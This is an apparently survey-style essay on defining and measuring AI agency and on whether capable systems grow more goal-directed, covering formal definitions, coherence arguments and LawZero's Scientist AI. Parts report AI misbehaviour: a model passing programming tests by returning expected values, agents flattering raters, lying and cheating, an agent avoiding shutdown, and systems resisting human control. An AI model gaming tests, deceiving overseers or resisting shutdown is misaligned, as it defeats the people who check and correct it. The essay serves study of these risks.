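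A system that is strong on one dimension and weak or absent on the others might also be called slightly agentic. A chess engine is the obvious example, and it is harmless because it can affect little beyond the game. Such a profile is less reassuring when someone could easily add what is missing, which is much easier to do for a language model than for a chess engine. Dung adds that a system with no efficacy of its own could still do great damage by deceiving the people who act for it, or could find ways to gain efficacy over time.

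"Slightly agentic" could also describe a system that is agentic only occasionally. A model might produce most of its text without weighing any consequences, but sometimes make a real plan. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that humans are like this too, since planning doesn't drive everything people do. An average score would be misleading for such a system. If a model planned in one run out of a thousand and people ran it a million times a day, it would plan a thousand times a day, yet a few hundred tests could easily miss it. Much then depends on whether the model keeps following its plan. The same essay requires that a system's later behaviour be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose earlier, and notes that people often fail at this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym and then doesn't. A rare plan that needs a month of follow-up will probably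 fail, but one that needs only a single command might succeed.

Finally, a system may be agentic only within a role or a scaffold. Much of the coding agent's score depends on its scaffold, because without the surrounding program the same network would have no efficacy and would stop after one reply. An operator can therefore end the agent by stopping the program. But a safety test of the model in one scaffold is weak evidence about the same model in another, and anyone who can write into the agent's record may be able to redirect it. *Position* describes language-model agents as "semantically sensitive", and as stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output. It recommends measuring how consistent and persistent each agent is before, during and after its release, rather than assuming that it will stay the same.

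These readings call for different precautions. A system that is weak on every dimension may only need to be watched for upgrades, while one that is strong on a single dimension needs limits on what people connect it to. A system that is agentic only some of the time needs many tests, as well as monitoring during use. If a system's agency depends on a scaffold, the whole product needs to be tested.

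### Whether agency is a quantity at all

Some social scientists object to treating agency as a matter of degree. In *Agents without Agency*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Timaite and Castelle argued that it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is increasing, and criticised both Chan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues for treating agency as something a model has more or less of. They draw on the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In their view, agency is something people ascribe to one another, and how they ascribe it varies with the observer and the setting. They cite a study in which only some of the people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent. They conclude that researchers should study when and why people start treating a system as an agent.

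Timaite and Castelle also worry that if the public believes a model is an agent, the company that sold it can more easily blame the model when something goes wrong. They think the idea of agency is meaningless without accountability, and they doubt that anyone regards today's AI agents as answerable for what they do. They ask whether a user would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

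The objection succeeds against any single score for agency. Dung would largely agree, since he denies that "more agency" always has a meaning. The objection is less convincing against the separate dimensions. People who disagree about the word "agency" can still run the same test of whether a coding agent tries another method after a failure, because its behavior doesn't depend on what they call it. Dennett's account also suggests that ascription and measurement are compatible, since an observer ascribes the goals, but the predictions that follow from them can turn out to be false.

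Research on how people ascribe agency would not replace such tests. Dung sets it aside because it finds that superficial features, such as a robot's appearance, strongly influence whether people think the robot has a mind. This research can explain why customers trust a product, but it reveals little about what the product will do in situations its instructions don't cover.

Chan and colleagues had already replied to a similar worry about blame. They separate agency from responsibility and compare developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They add that people who think AI agency is impossible won't notice when they are giving up their own agency to AI systems. The separation is logically sound, since calling a system an agent doesn't excuse its maker. But it doesn't remove the incentive that Timaite and Castelle describe, because a company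 can still publicly blame the agent.

These replies answer only part of the objection. Efficacy depends on what people have connected a model to and what they let it do without asking, so it isn't a property of the model itself. The same network could score 0 in a chat window and 2 in a coding product. People also choose which dimensions to include and how much each one should count, and experiments can't settle that choice. If "agency" means being answerable to others, no test of behaviour will establish it. Agency in this sense seems to be a different concept, which may be more useful to courts than to engineers.

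Disagreement over the word "agent" already has practical consequences, according to *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS compared companies' definitions of an AI agent on seven features, including memory, planning, learning and reliance on a language model. Autonomy was the only feature every company required, and they disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a chatbot for a sonnet has used a rudimentary agent. In a remark that Willison collected in May 2026, Boris Mann made the same complaint about counting agents, saying that having "11 AI agents" means about as much as having 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs.

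CSIS is mainly concerned with military buyers. Testers can't set one standard for "agents" if the word covers both a short script and a system that helps commanders make decisions. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" might receive little more than a chatbot, or a system that does more on its own than the buyer realised, and either would meet the request. CSIS supports this with company definitions and hypothetical cases but cites no purchase that went wrong, so it makes a good case that the confusion exists and a weaker one for how much damage it does.

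CSIS shares Timaite and Castelle's view that agency arises from relations between people and technology, but it proposes another list. Sellers would have to state what a system can start by itself, what needs a person's approval, where the system fits into an organisation's decisions and who answers for its mistakes. Agents that can use tools on critical systems with little supervision would then face demanding tests in realistic scenarios, and tools that only give advice would face lighter ones.

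## Mathematical definitions of an agent

Testers who use a list of components must judge for themselves how much planning or goal-directedness a system shows. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Some start from Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system is an agent to the extent that assuming it has goals predicts its behaviour well. To express this mathematically, they had to choose a baseline to compare the prediction against.

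### A goal or a fixed rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal, though it may make mistakes. The system is probably an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a rule does.

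A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, because "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposes AlphaGo's moves is much easier to describe as an agent, even when it runs without any search, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while its full rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

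In symbols, let $M_g$ be the probability that goals give to the observed outputs, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and let $M_d$ be the same average for rules. An observer who starts out undecided can then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate rules chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were roughly 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to 1 that it was a device. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. When the triangle took 66 steps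 to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, it was still judged an agent with near certainty.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The triangle was almost certainly an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise a fixed rule explained the run better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on such assumptions and call it subjective. Whether to allow for changes of goal would also matter for a base model that writes a smuggler's plans in one paragraph and a border guard's in the next.

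### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it wanted to stop the water, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

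Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Stepping right therefore wins the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left wins it 30% of the time. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes where it meant to only 25% of the time, the two percentages swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had the chance to learn about the ice will then step left in order to slide right, while one that steps right out of habit will keep stepping right.

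Moving the cheese should also change the policy. In symbols, let $\tilde D$ be the mouse's policy and $\tilde U$ the rule that determines which position wins the cheese. The mouse is an agent with respect to the cheese if, for some pair of settings $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = a)) \neq P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = b))$$

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the rule and keeps everything else fixed. The difference must also disappear when the mouse's choices no longer affect anything, because otherwise the policy might be changing for an unrelated reason.

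The same kind of experiment can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach other goals. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the slipperiness of the ice. Reaching a particular square is therefore only an instrumental goal.

### During training and after it

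The result of the test depends on when the experimenter makes the change. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. So the thermostat on its own is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy won't adapt unless someone retrains it.

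The training algorithm adjusts a base model's network to earn a good prediction score, and a different scoring rule would produce a different network. The algorithm and network together therefore pass the test, but only with respect to the score, because the predictions don't influence the text that comes next. After training, the network alone fails the test. If someone connected its output to a program that deletes files, its words would have different effects, but it would still assign them the same probabilities.

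In reinforcement learning on tasks, the training process adapts the model to the effects of its actions in an environment. If developers had swapped the commands "save" and "delete" in the practice environments, training would have produced a model that types "delete" to save a file. If they swap the commands only after training, the model's first attempt will probably go wrong, but a model running in a loop receives the result as text. If it has learned to check results and correct itself, it will switch to "delete" without any change to its weights, the internal numbers that training sets, whereas a model that has only learned a habit will keep typing "save".

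Whether that counts as adaptation under the definition depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system. If the record of the run is an input, the rule that turns records into commands stayed the same throughout. If the record is part of the system, the system's rule changed after the failure. The second boundary seems more useful for something like the traveller's booking system, because the model and its record act together. It also fits how Kenton and colleagues treat people, whom they count as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them about a change. They mention that ordinary language is an easy way to tell people, and it now works on language models too.

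A base model can seem to pass in this way, since a character in its text may press the right button after the story mentions that two buttons are swapped. According to janus's simulator account, the character is adapting, not the network.

Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about what a system needs in order to adapt to many different changes. It applies to systems that make a single kind of decision and learn of each change before they choose. If such a system does nearly as well as possible under every change in a broad family, an observer who knows its goal can reconstruct an approximate model of the relevant causes and effects from its choices alone. The closer its choices are to the best ones, the more accurate the reconstruction. The theorem doesn't show where the system stores this model, or whether the stored form is recognisable.

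### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test determines whether or not a system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives the probability that a system is an agent, but a 90% probability doesn't mean the system is 90% agentic. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is.

The tester first picks a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese. Then the tester imagines a range of model mice that reach it with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting model mouse predicts the real mouse than a random guess does. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, the formula is

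$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Entropy is a measure of randomness. The symbol $\hat\pi$ ranges over the model mice, $D$ ranges over the decisions, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the mouse can observe when it decides. The number of options is $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$, so the last term is the accuracy of a random guess. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means an average over what the real mouse does.

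Suppose the mouse chooses once between left and right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which. If it goes to the cheese a fraction $p$ of the time, the best-fitting model mouse does so too, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MEG} = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Accuracy of the best model mouse (average log-probability) | Accuracy of a random guess | Score |
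|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five scores just over a quarter of the maximum, because its wrong turns count heavily against the prediction. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores 0 for seeking the cheese, since it reaches it only half the time.

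The last row looks odd because a mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as highly as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be accidental, and consistent avoidance is also unlikely to be accidental. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

Scores from different tasks are hard to compare. The formula sums over decisions, so a mouse that makes ten such choices can score up to 6.9. Easy goals also produce low scores, because reaching a goal is weak evidence of trying to when many ways of playing would reach it. MacDermott and colleagues ran their measure in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and a perfect player's score fell as they added more goal squares.

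The score also depends on what the tester counts as a possible goal. Any system without randomness is perfectly directed towards producing the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text. For the booking system, a better target would be whether the traveller gets a ticket.

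The three definitions give different results for a thermostat. Under one, a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one gets the maximum score for keeping the temperature steady. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, and Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent unless the analysis includes its designers.

### What behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think the existing measures show how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

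MacDermott and colleagues consider a maze that contains no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering about. Their formula gives both mice 0, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of a goal, and they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is no goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a low score as a sign of safety, since a system may score 0 only because it has had no opportunity to pursue its goal. Everitt and colleagues propose a measure that takes a system's abilities into account. The experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe would also help, because an experimenter could put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse changes course.

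A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This problem affects Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues most directly, because both calculations need a list or class of candidate goals. If the triangle had headed for an empty corner of the grid, no candidate goal would have matched. Kenton and colleagues don't need a list of goals, but they do need a list of variables, and they acknowledge that the choice of variables affects the result. If the tester leaves hunger out of the diagram, the mouse will appear to want the cheese for its own sake.

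*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, replies to this objection that a formal measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals. This seems right but incomplete. Other people can check the claim that the mouse scores 0.69 for cheese and 0.1 for yellow objects, and an experimenter can distinguish the two goals by adding a yellow brick. But someone still has to think of the goal that matters, and with a large language model, that goal may not be among the candidates.

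Even a complete list wouldn't always be enough, because behaviour reflects beliefs as well as goals. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese and be wrong about where it is. The difference hardly matters in a familiar maze, but it starts to matter when someone shows the mouse where the cheese is.

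Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the measures work for several agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams assume a single agent. Kenton and colleagues allow for more than one, but their procedure wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, which is a problem for a test of AI assistants.

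### Limits on predicting new behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that some uncertainty remains even when the observer knows the system's goal. They assume that the system always chooses the best action according to its model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, and that the observer can see everything that happens during training.

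In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%. The system then gets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that match the training data exactly. In one, A helps 80% of these patients and B helps 20%. In the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

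Observers can sometimes rule out an action in advance. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in training. But the observer can't rule out any action if the system learns that something has changed without learning how, or if it has picked up a goal of its own that could be anything.

These results most weaken the case for using a high score from MacDermott and colleagues' formula, or a confident verdict from Orseau and colleagues', to predict behaviour in new conditions. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. Kenton and colleagues' definition is less affected, because testing it means changing the conditions, though each experiment covers only the changes tried. Bellot and colleagues also prove that more varied testing narrows the uncertainty. Richens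 and Everitt's theorem is close to the extreme case, in which an observer who watches the system under a whole family of changes can recover its model of the world.

Another possible reply is to look inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, combine the intentional stance with evidence from a model's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical, because different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could tell the tasks apart no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against the whole approach, since researchers can also study a network's activity while it works. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language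 Model Agents*, recovered a rough map of a grid from a language model's activity as it moved through it. A tester can use such a map to judge the model's moves by where the model seems to place the goal, and so begin to distinguish a mistaken belief about the goal's location from a lack of interest in reaching it.

### From a definition to a measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Stating those assumptions also makes a claim about agency precise enough to test. For example, "This coding agent is trying to avoid being shut down" becomes testable once someone specifies whether the system includes the scaffold and its record, which actions count, which outcome the system is claimed to favour, and what the rival explanation is. Kenton and colleagues' definition also requires specifying what change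 should make the system behave differently, and whether that change happens before or after training.

None of this work measures how agentic any particular large model is. Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al. tested their formulas in small grids, and Kenton et al. worked through diagrams of simple systems. Computing MacDermott et al.'s score also requires running different policies in the environment of interest, and may be infeasible in large settings. In September 2026, Levine was still inviting mathematicians to find definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or the lack of them. To find out how agentic a given language model is, someone has to run it on tasks, change the effects of its actions, and record whether it then acts differently.

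## Arguments over whether more capable systems will be more agentic

Someone who predicts that AI will become more agentic as it improves could mean that it will have more ability to carry out long plans, more tendency to pursue goals, or more freedom to act because people grant it. The traveller's booking system has the ability if it could arrange a month in Portugal, with trains, a visa and a room in each town, when asked. It has the tendency if it uses that ability to pursue a goal without prompting, for example by looking for another flight after a cancellation that nobody mentioned. It has the freedom if the traveller has given it her card number.

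Nearly everyone expects ability to rise with capability, because carrying out long plans is part of what people mean by capability. People decide how much freedom a system has, such as whether to give it a card number, and their decision need not depend on how capable it is. Most of the disagreement is about tendency, or whether a system that became much better at planning would also pursue goals more, including goals that nobody gave it.

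*The Agency Overhang*, a post from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, so its prediction is about ability. GPT-4 could do many short tasks superhumanly well but lost track during long ones. The post warned that a better scaffold or new training might close this gap within weeks or months, before people had prepared for it. The gap has since narrowed a great deal, but over about three years.

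### What customers will pay for

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the best-known economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which would give people information and leave every action to them. Gwern first argues that agents will outcompete tools because a person in the loop is slow and expensive. A share-trading program that waits for someone to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't wait. This argument is about how much freedom a system has to act, since the two programs could contain the same model.

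His second reply is that agency improves ability. To learn or reason well, a system has to choose which data to study, which calculation to run next, what to look up and when to stop. These choices are actions with consequences, even inside a computer. An agent that has learned to make them well should give better answers than a pure tool, so even a customer who only wants answers has a reason to prefer it. Current models provide some support for this, because they do better on hard questions when they can search and run code. But a system that is good at choosing its next search doesn't necessarily pursue anything once it has the answer.

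In the 2023 conversation that Wiblin and Rodriguez released, Wiblin added that some scientists would want the glory of creating a digital person, besides any money. He thought agents would arrive even if only a tenth of the field worked on them. As he understood it, few sceptics thought agents were impossible, and he answered any who did by pointing to the existence of humans.

Events have supported the economic argument about ability and freedom, since companies now sell their best models as agents. The argument supports only a limited rise in tendency, because customers want a system that keeps working on the task they set and would pay nothing extra for one with projects of its own. If such projects appear, they probably come from how developers train the models.

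### What training rewards

In September 2026, after several serious incidents with AI agents, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that goal-seeking comes from four kinds of training.

The first is imitation. People with goals wrote the training text, so a model that reproduces their patterns also reproduces some of their goals, including staying alive and in control of their circumstances. The other three are forms of reinforcement learning. Developers train models on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever private reasoning leads to the right answer. They train them on tasks that require using tools or interacting with other people, which strengthens actions that complete the task. They also train them on approval from human raters or from AI systems that predict what raters would like. Approval is the vaguest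 of these targets, and a model can gain it by flattering raters or withholding information from them.

Bengio argues that a system trained like this behaves as if rewards were still coming after training ends. In his account, it roughly searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and larger models with more training search better. If so, people can predict what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. He uses "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, without implying anything about consciousness, and presents the account as a set of hypotheses.

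Rewarding a model for a result does not necessarily make it pursue that result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The agent had become very competent, but it was not pursuing the coin, and it may only have had a habit of heading for the end. So it seems reasonable to expect reinforcement learning to make models more goal-directed, but much less safe to assume that anyone can infer their goals from the reward.

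Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, place more importance on how difficult the training problems are. Their online page *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that each approach to an easy problem works 90% of the time. A model that tries once succeeds on 90% of such problems, and one that keeps trying succeeds on nearly all of them, so training favours persistence only slightly. If each approach to a hard problem works 10% of the time, a model that tries once succeeds on 10% of such problems, but one that makes ten independent attempts succeeds on 65% ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). Training reinforces what successful runs have in common, which on hard problems includes persistence.

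This is the most direct argument that ability and tendency rise together, because the same training produces both. But it applies only to persistence within a task. A model can learn to make ten attempts at a proof without learning to want anything when it has no proof to find. Developers can also reward other behavior, such as stopping to ask when a task turns out to be impossible. How well that works depends on whether they can tell real success from fake. Yudkowsky and Soares's page cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Anthropic did not want this, but a model that cheats undetected in training earns the same reward as one that does the work.

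### A small push

Ajeya Cotra argues that, even before reinforcement learning, a text predictor already has most of the knowledge of the world it needs to act. If so, a small amount of further training would be enough for it to start using that knowledge for a purpose.

For this reason, Cotra said in the same podcast episode that it was more important to stop training bigger models than to hold off on adding goals to pure predictors. Wiblin had suggested that the world could agree to hold off if such predictors are fairly safe. Cotra argued that once a large model exists, it is very hard to prevent someone from pushing it towards agency, and the resulting agent can use everything the model has learned about hacking or deceiving people.

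People started pushing models to act as agents almost immediately. *The Agency Overhang* reports that within a day of the release of AutoGPT, an early scaffold that had GPT-4 write its own next instructions, someone had told it to cause as much destruction as possible. It didn't get far, because language models in scaffolds were then much worse than human programmers. Developers have since used a lot of reinforcement learning to make models reliable over long tasks, so the push seems to have been larger than Cotra's phrase suggests, at least for ability.

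Cotra and Wiblin both expected agents to arise because people tried to build them, not by accident. Cotra's argument therefore implies that better predictors make agents cheaper to build and more powerful, but not that a better predictor is itself more agentic.

### Money pumps

According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would lead it to waste resources. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone trains the system.

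Suppose a booking agent prefers Lisbon to Porto, Porto to Faro, and Faro to Lisbon. It holds a ticket to Lisbon and will pay £1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. If a dealer offers it tickets to Faro, then Porto, then Lisbon, it will accept each swap and end up with a ticket to Lisbon again, £3 poorer.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Ticket it then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faro for Lisbon | It prefers Faro to Lisbon | Faro | £1 |
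| Porto for Faro | It prefers Porto to Faro | Porto | £2 |
| Lisbon for Porto | It prefers Lisbon to Porto | Lisbon | £3 |

The agent ends with the ticket it started with and £3 less. The dealer can repeat this until the agent has no money left, which is why philosophers call it a money pump.

An agent cannot have such a cycle if it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the outcome with the higher number. The cycle would require $u(\text{Lisbon}) > u(\text{Porto}) > u(\text{Faro}) > u(\text{Lisbon})$, and no number is greater than itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms will choose as if it were maximising its average utility, weighted by probability. Some writers on AI combined the two points to argue that capable agents will get rid of any pattern that lets others exploit them for money,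 and so will end up maximising a utility function and pursuing a goal relentlessly.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a 2018 essay that the conclusion is too weak to be worrying. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. Under such a function, a robot that twitches forever is a perfect maximiser. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar point with a rock, which one could describe as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Even the agent in the table may have made no mistake, if it likes swapping tickets and considers £1 a swap a fair price.

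The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else adopt strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that obeys their axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility, but they did not prove that an agent loses anything by violating those axioms.

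One of the axioms is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often have gaps. The traveller may have no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo, and adding £10 to either one may not give her a preference. She might therefore swap Lisbon plus £10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Lisbon without the £10, and end up £10 worse off. Thornley argues that she can avoid such losses by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse plain Lisbon because she had turned down Lisbon plus £10, and she would still have no utility function.

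Foresight weakens even the original pump. If the agent knows all three offers are coming, it can work backwards from the last. It would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with Lisbon and £3 poorer. It prefers to keep Faro and be £1 poorer, so it refuses the second offer. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that work on some agents with foresight, but each depends on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

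The argument from the theorems holds only conditionally. If a system already has preferences about things like money or time, and someone penalises it for wasting them, it will probably become more consistent about them. Training on completed tasks often does penalise waste, but in that case the pressure towards consistency comes from the training, and the theorems add little to Bengio's argument. They give no reason to expect goals in a system that has none. Whether larger models choose more consistently is an empirical question.

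A system can also be an agent without being coherent. Cotra said that AI systems may well have messy psychologies and conflicting goals, as people do, and could still come to resist human control. Wiblin agreed, pointing out that people with conflicting goals have still sought power. The failure of the coherence argument therefore removes one reason to expect dangerous agents but doesn't show that they are unlikely.

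### A predictor that does not act

If goals come mainly from training, developers might avoid them by training differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a system meant to avoid such goals, called Scientist AI, in February 2025, and Bengio launched an organisation in Montreal, LawZero, to build it. According to an overview among LawZero's research papers, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the means to act), each a matter of degree. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances.

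LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* and a technical paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how Scientist AI would work. Its central part is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

An ordinary base model learns to continue whatever people wrote, including their threats and lies. For Scientist AI, a program would first label each piece of training text. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code would count as facts, and nearly everything else would become a record that somebody said something. For example, a claim from a Flat Earth website would become the fact that the site made the claim in 2025. The Predictor would then have to explain why someone would say this, and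 one possible explanation is that it is true. It should therefore learn about people's goals without adopting them.

LawZero calls its training rule "consequence-invariance." The Predictor's score depends only on how well it fits a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. A predictor could learn to do something similar if its training rewarded forecasts that came true after people had heard them. Training on fixed data doesn't reward this. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, because that is just another question about the world.

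The last part is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the program around the Predictor uses it to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer. The same check could apply to another AI's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the results, and fixed thresholds determine whether the installation goes ahead.

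A Predictor could still turn out dangerous by chance, for instance by consistently underestimating one kind of harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before any training, in any group of possible Predictors that fit the training target about equally well. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

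The theorem is useful only if $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the guardrail watches over a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 misjudged replies to each. If each misjudgement occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, all 10,000 would occur together in a share of $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Mistakes in neural networks are usually related, so the real share could be far larger. A Predictor that had never learned that flattery can harm people, for example, might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous, and that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be calculated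 directly in practice.

So far LawZero has published more theory than results from a working system. The 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor, and it lists requirements for the program that labels the data but doesn't provide that program. LawZero researchers have also published experiments in which existing language models detected interference with their own internal activity, but these don't test Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components at scale. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

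Cotra's less strict alternative is a system with only short-term aims. She suspected that developers could build excellent scientific systems this way, and that doing so might not be especially difficult. Such a system might choose the next experiment without having any goal for the laboratory's future. She doubted whether developers would have the time or the will to try, since making a system goal-directed seemed to be the easiest way to make it capable.

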